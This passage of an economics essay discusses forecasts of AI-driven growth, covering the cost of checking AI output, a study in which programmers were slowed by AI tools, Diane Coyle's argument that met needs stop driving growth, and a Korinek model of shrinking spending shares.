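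The tax lowers the cost saving in the forecasting formula. If checking used up half of the 40 percent saving that Aghion and Bunel assume, their ten-year gain would fall from 6.8 to 3.4 percent, still five times Acemoglu's. Frey's most striking evidence is a trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI. But those programmers used tools from early 2025, which were far weaker than current agents, and worked on code they already knew well. The argument is stronger in law and medicine, where the cost of checking has not fallen as fast as the cost of drafting. Frey also warns that firms that hire fewer juniors will eventually run short of people able to check, a problem that would not appear in any current productivity figure.

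Diane Coyle, another economist, objects to forecasts that look only at what AI can supply. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), she argues that growth comes from meeting people's needs, and that a need stops driving growth once a technology has met it cheaply. An hour of good reading light took about three hours' work to pay for in the mid-nineteenth century, but less than half a second's work by the late twentieth. Electricity generation is now only about 2 percent of the UK economy and printing 0.5 percent, though the economy could not do without either.

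Korinek and colleagues' model contains a version of this effect. Suppose AI can do tasks that make up 30 percent of spending, and their price falls by 90 percent. Because people cannot easily replace other goods and services with more of these tasks, the tasks' share of spending falls to about 12 percent. A further 10 percent cut in their cost would then save 1.2 percent of total spending instead of 3 percent. Growth would depend increasingly on whatever AI had not made cheap, which Coyle expects to include trust and human relationships. This is a reason not to extend a few years of rapid growth far into the future, although the early gains would be just as large. New needs could restart the process, as they did when cheap electricity led people to want refrigerators and radios.
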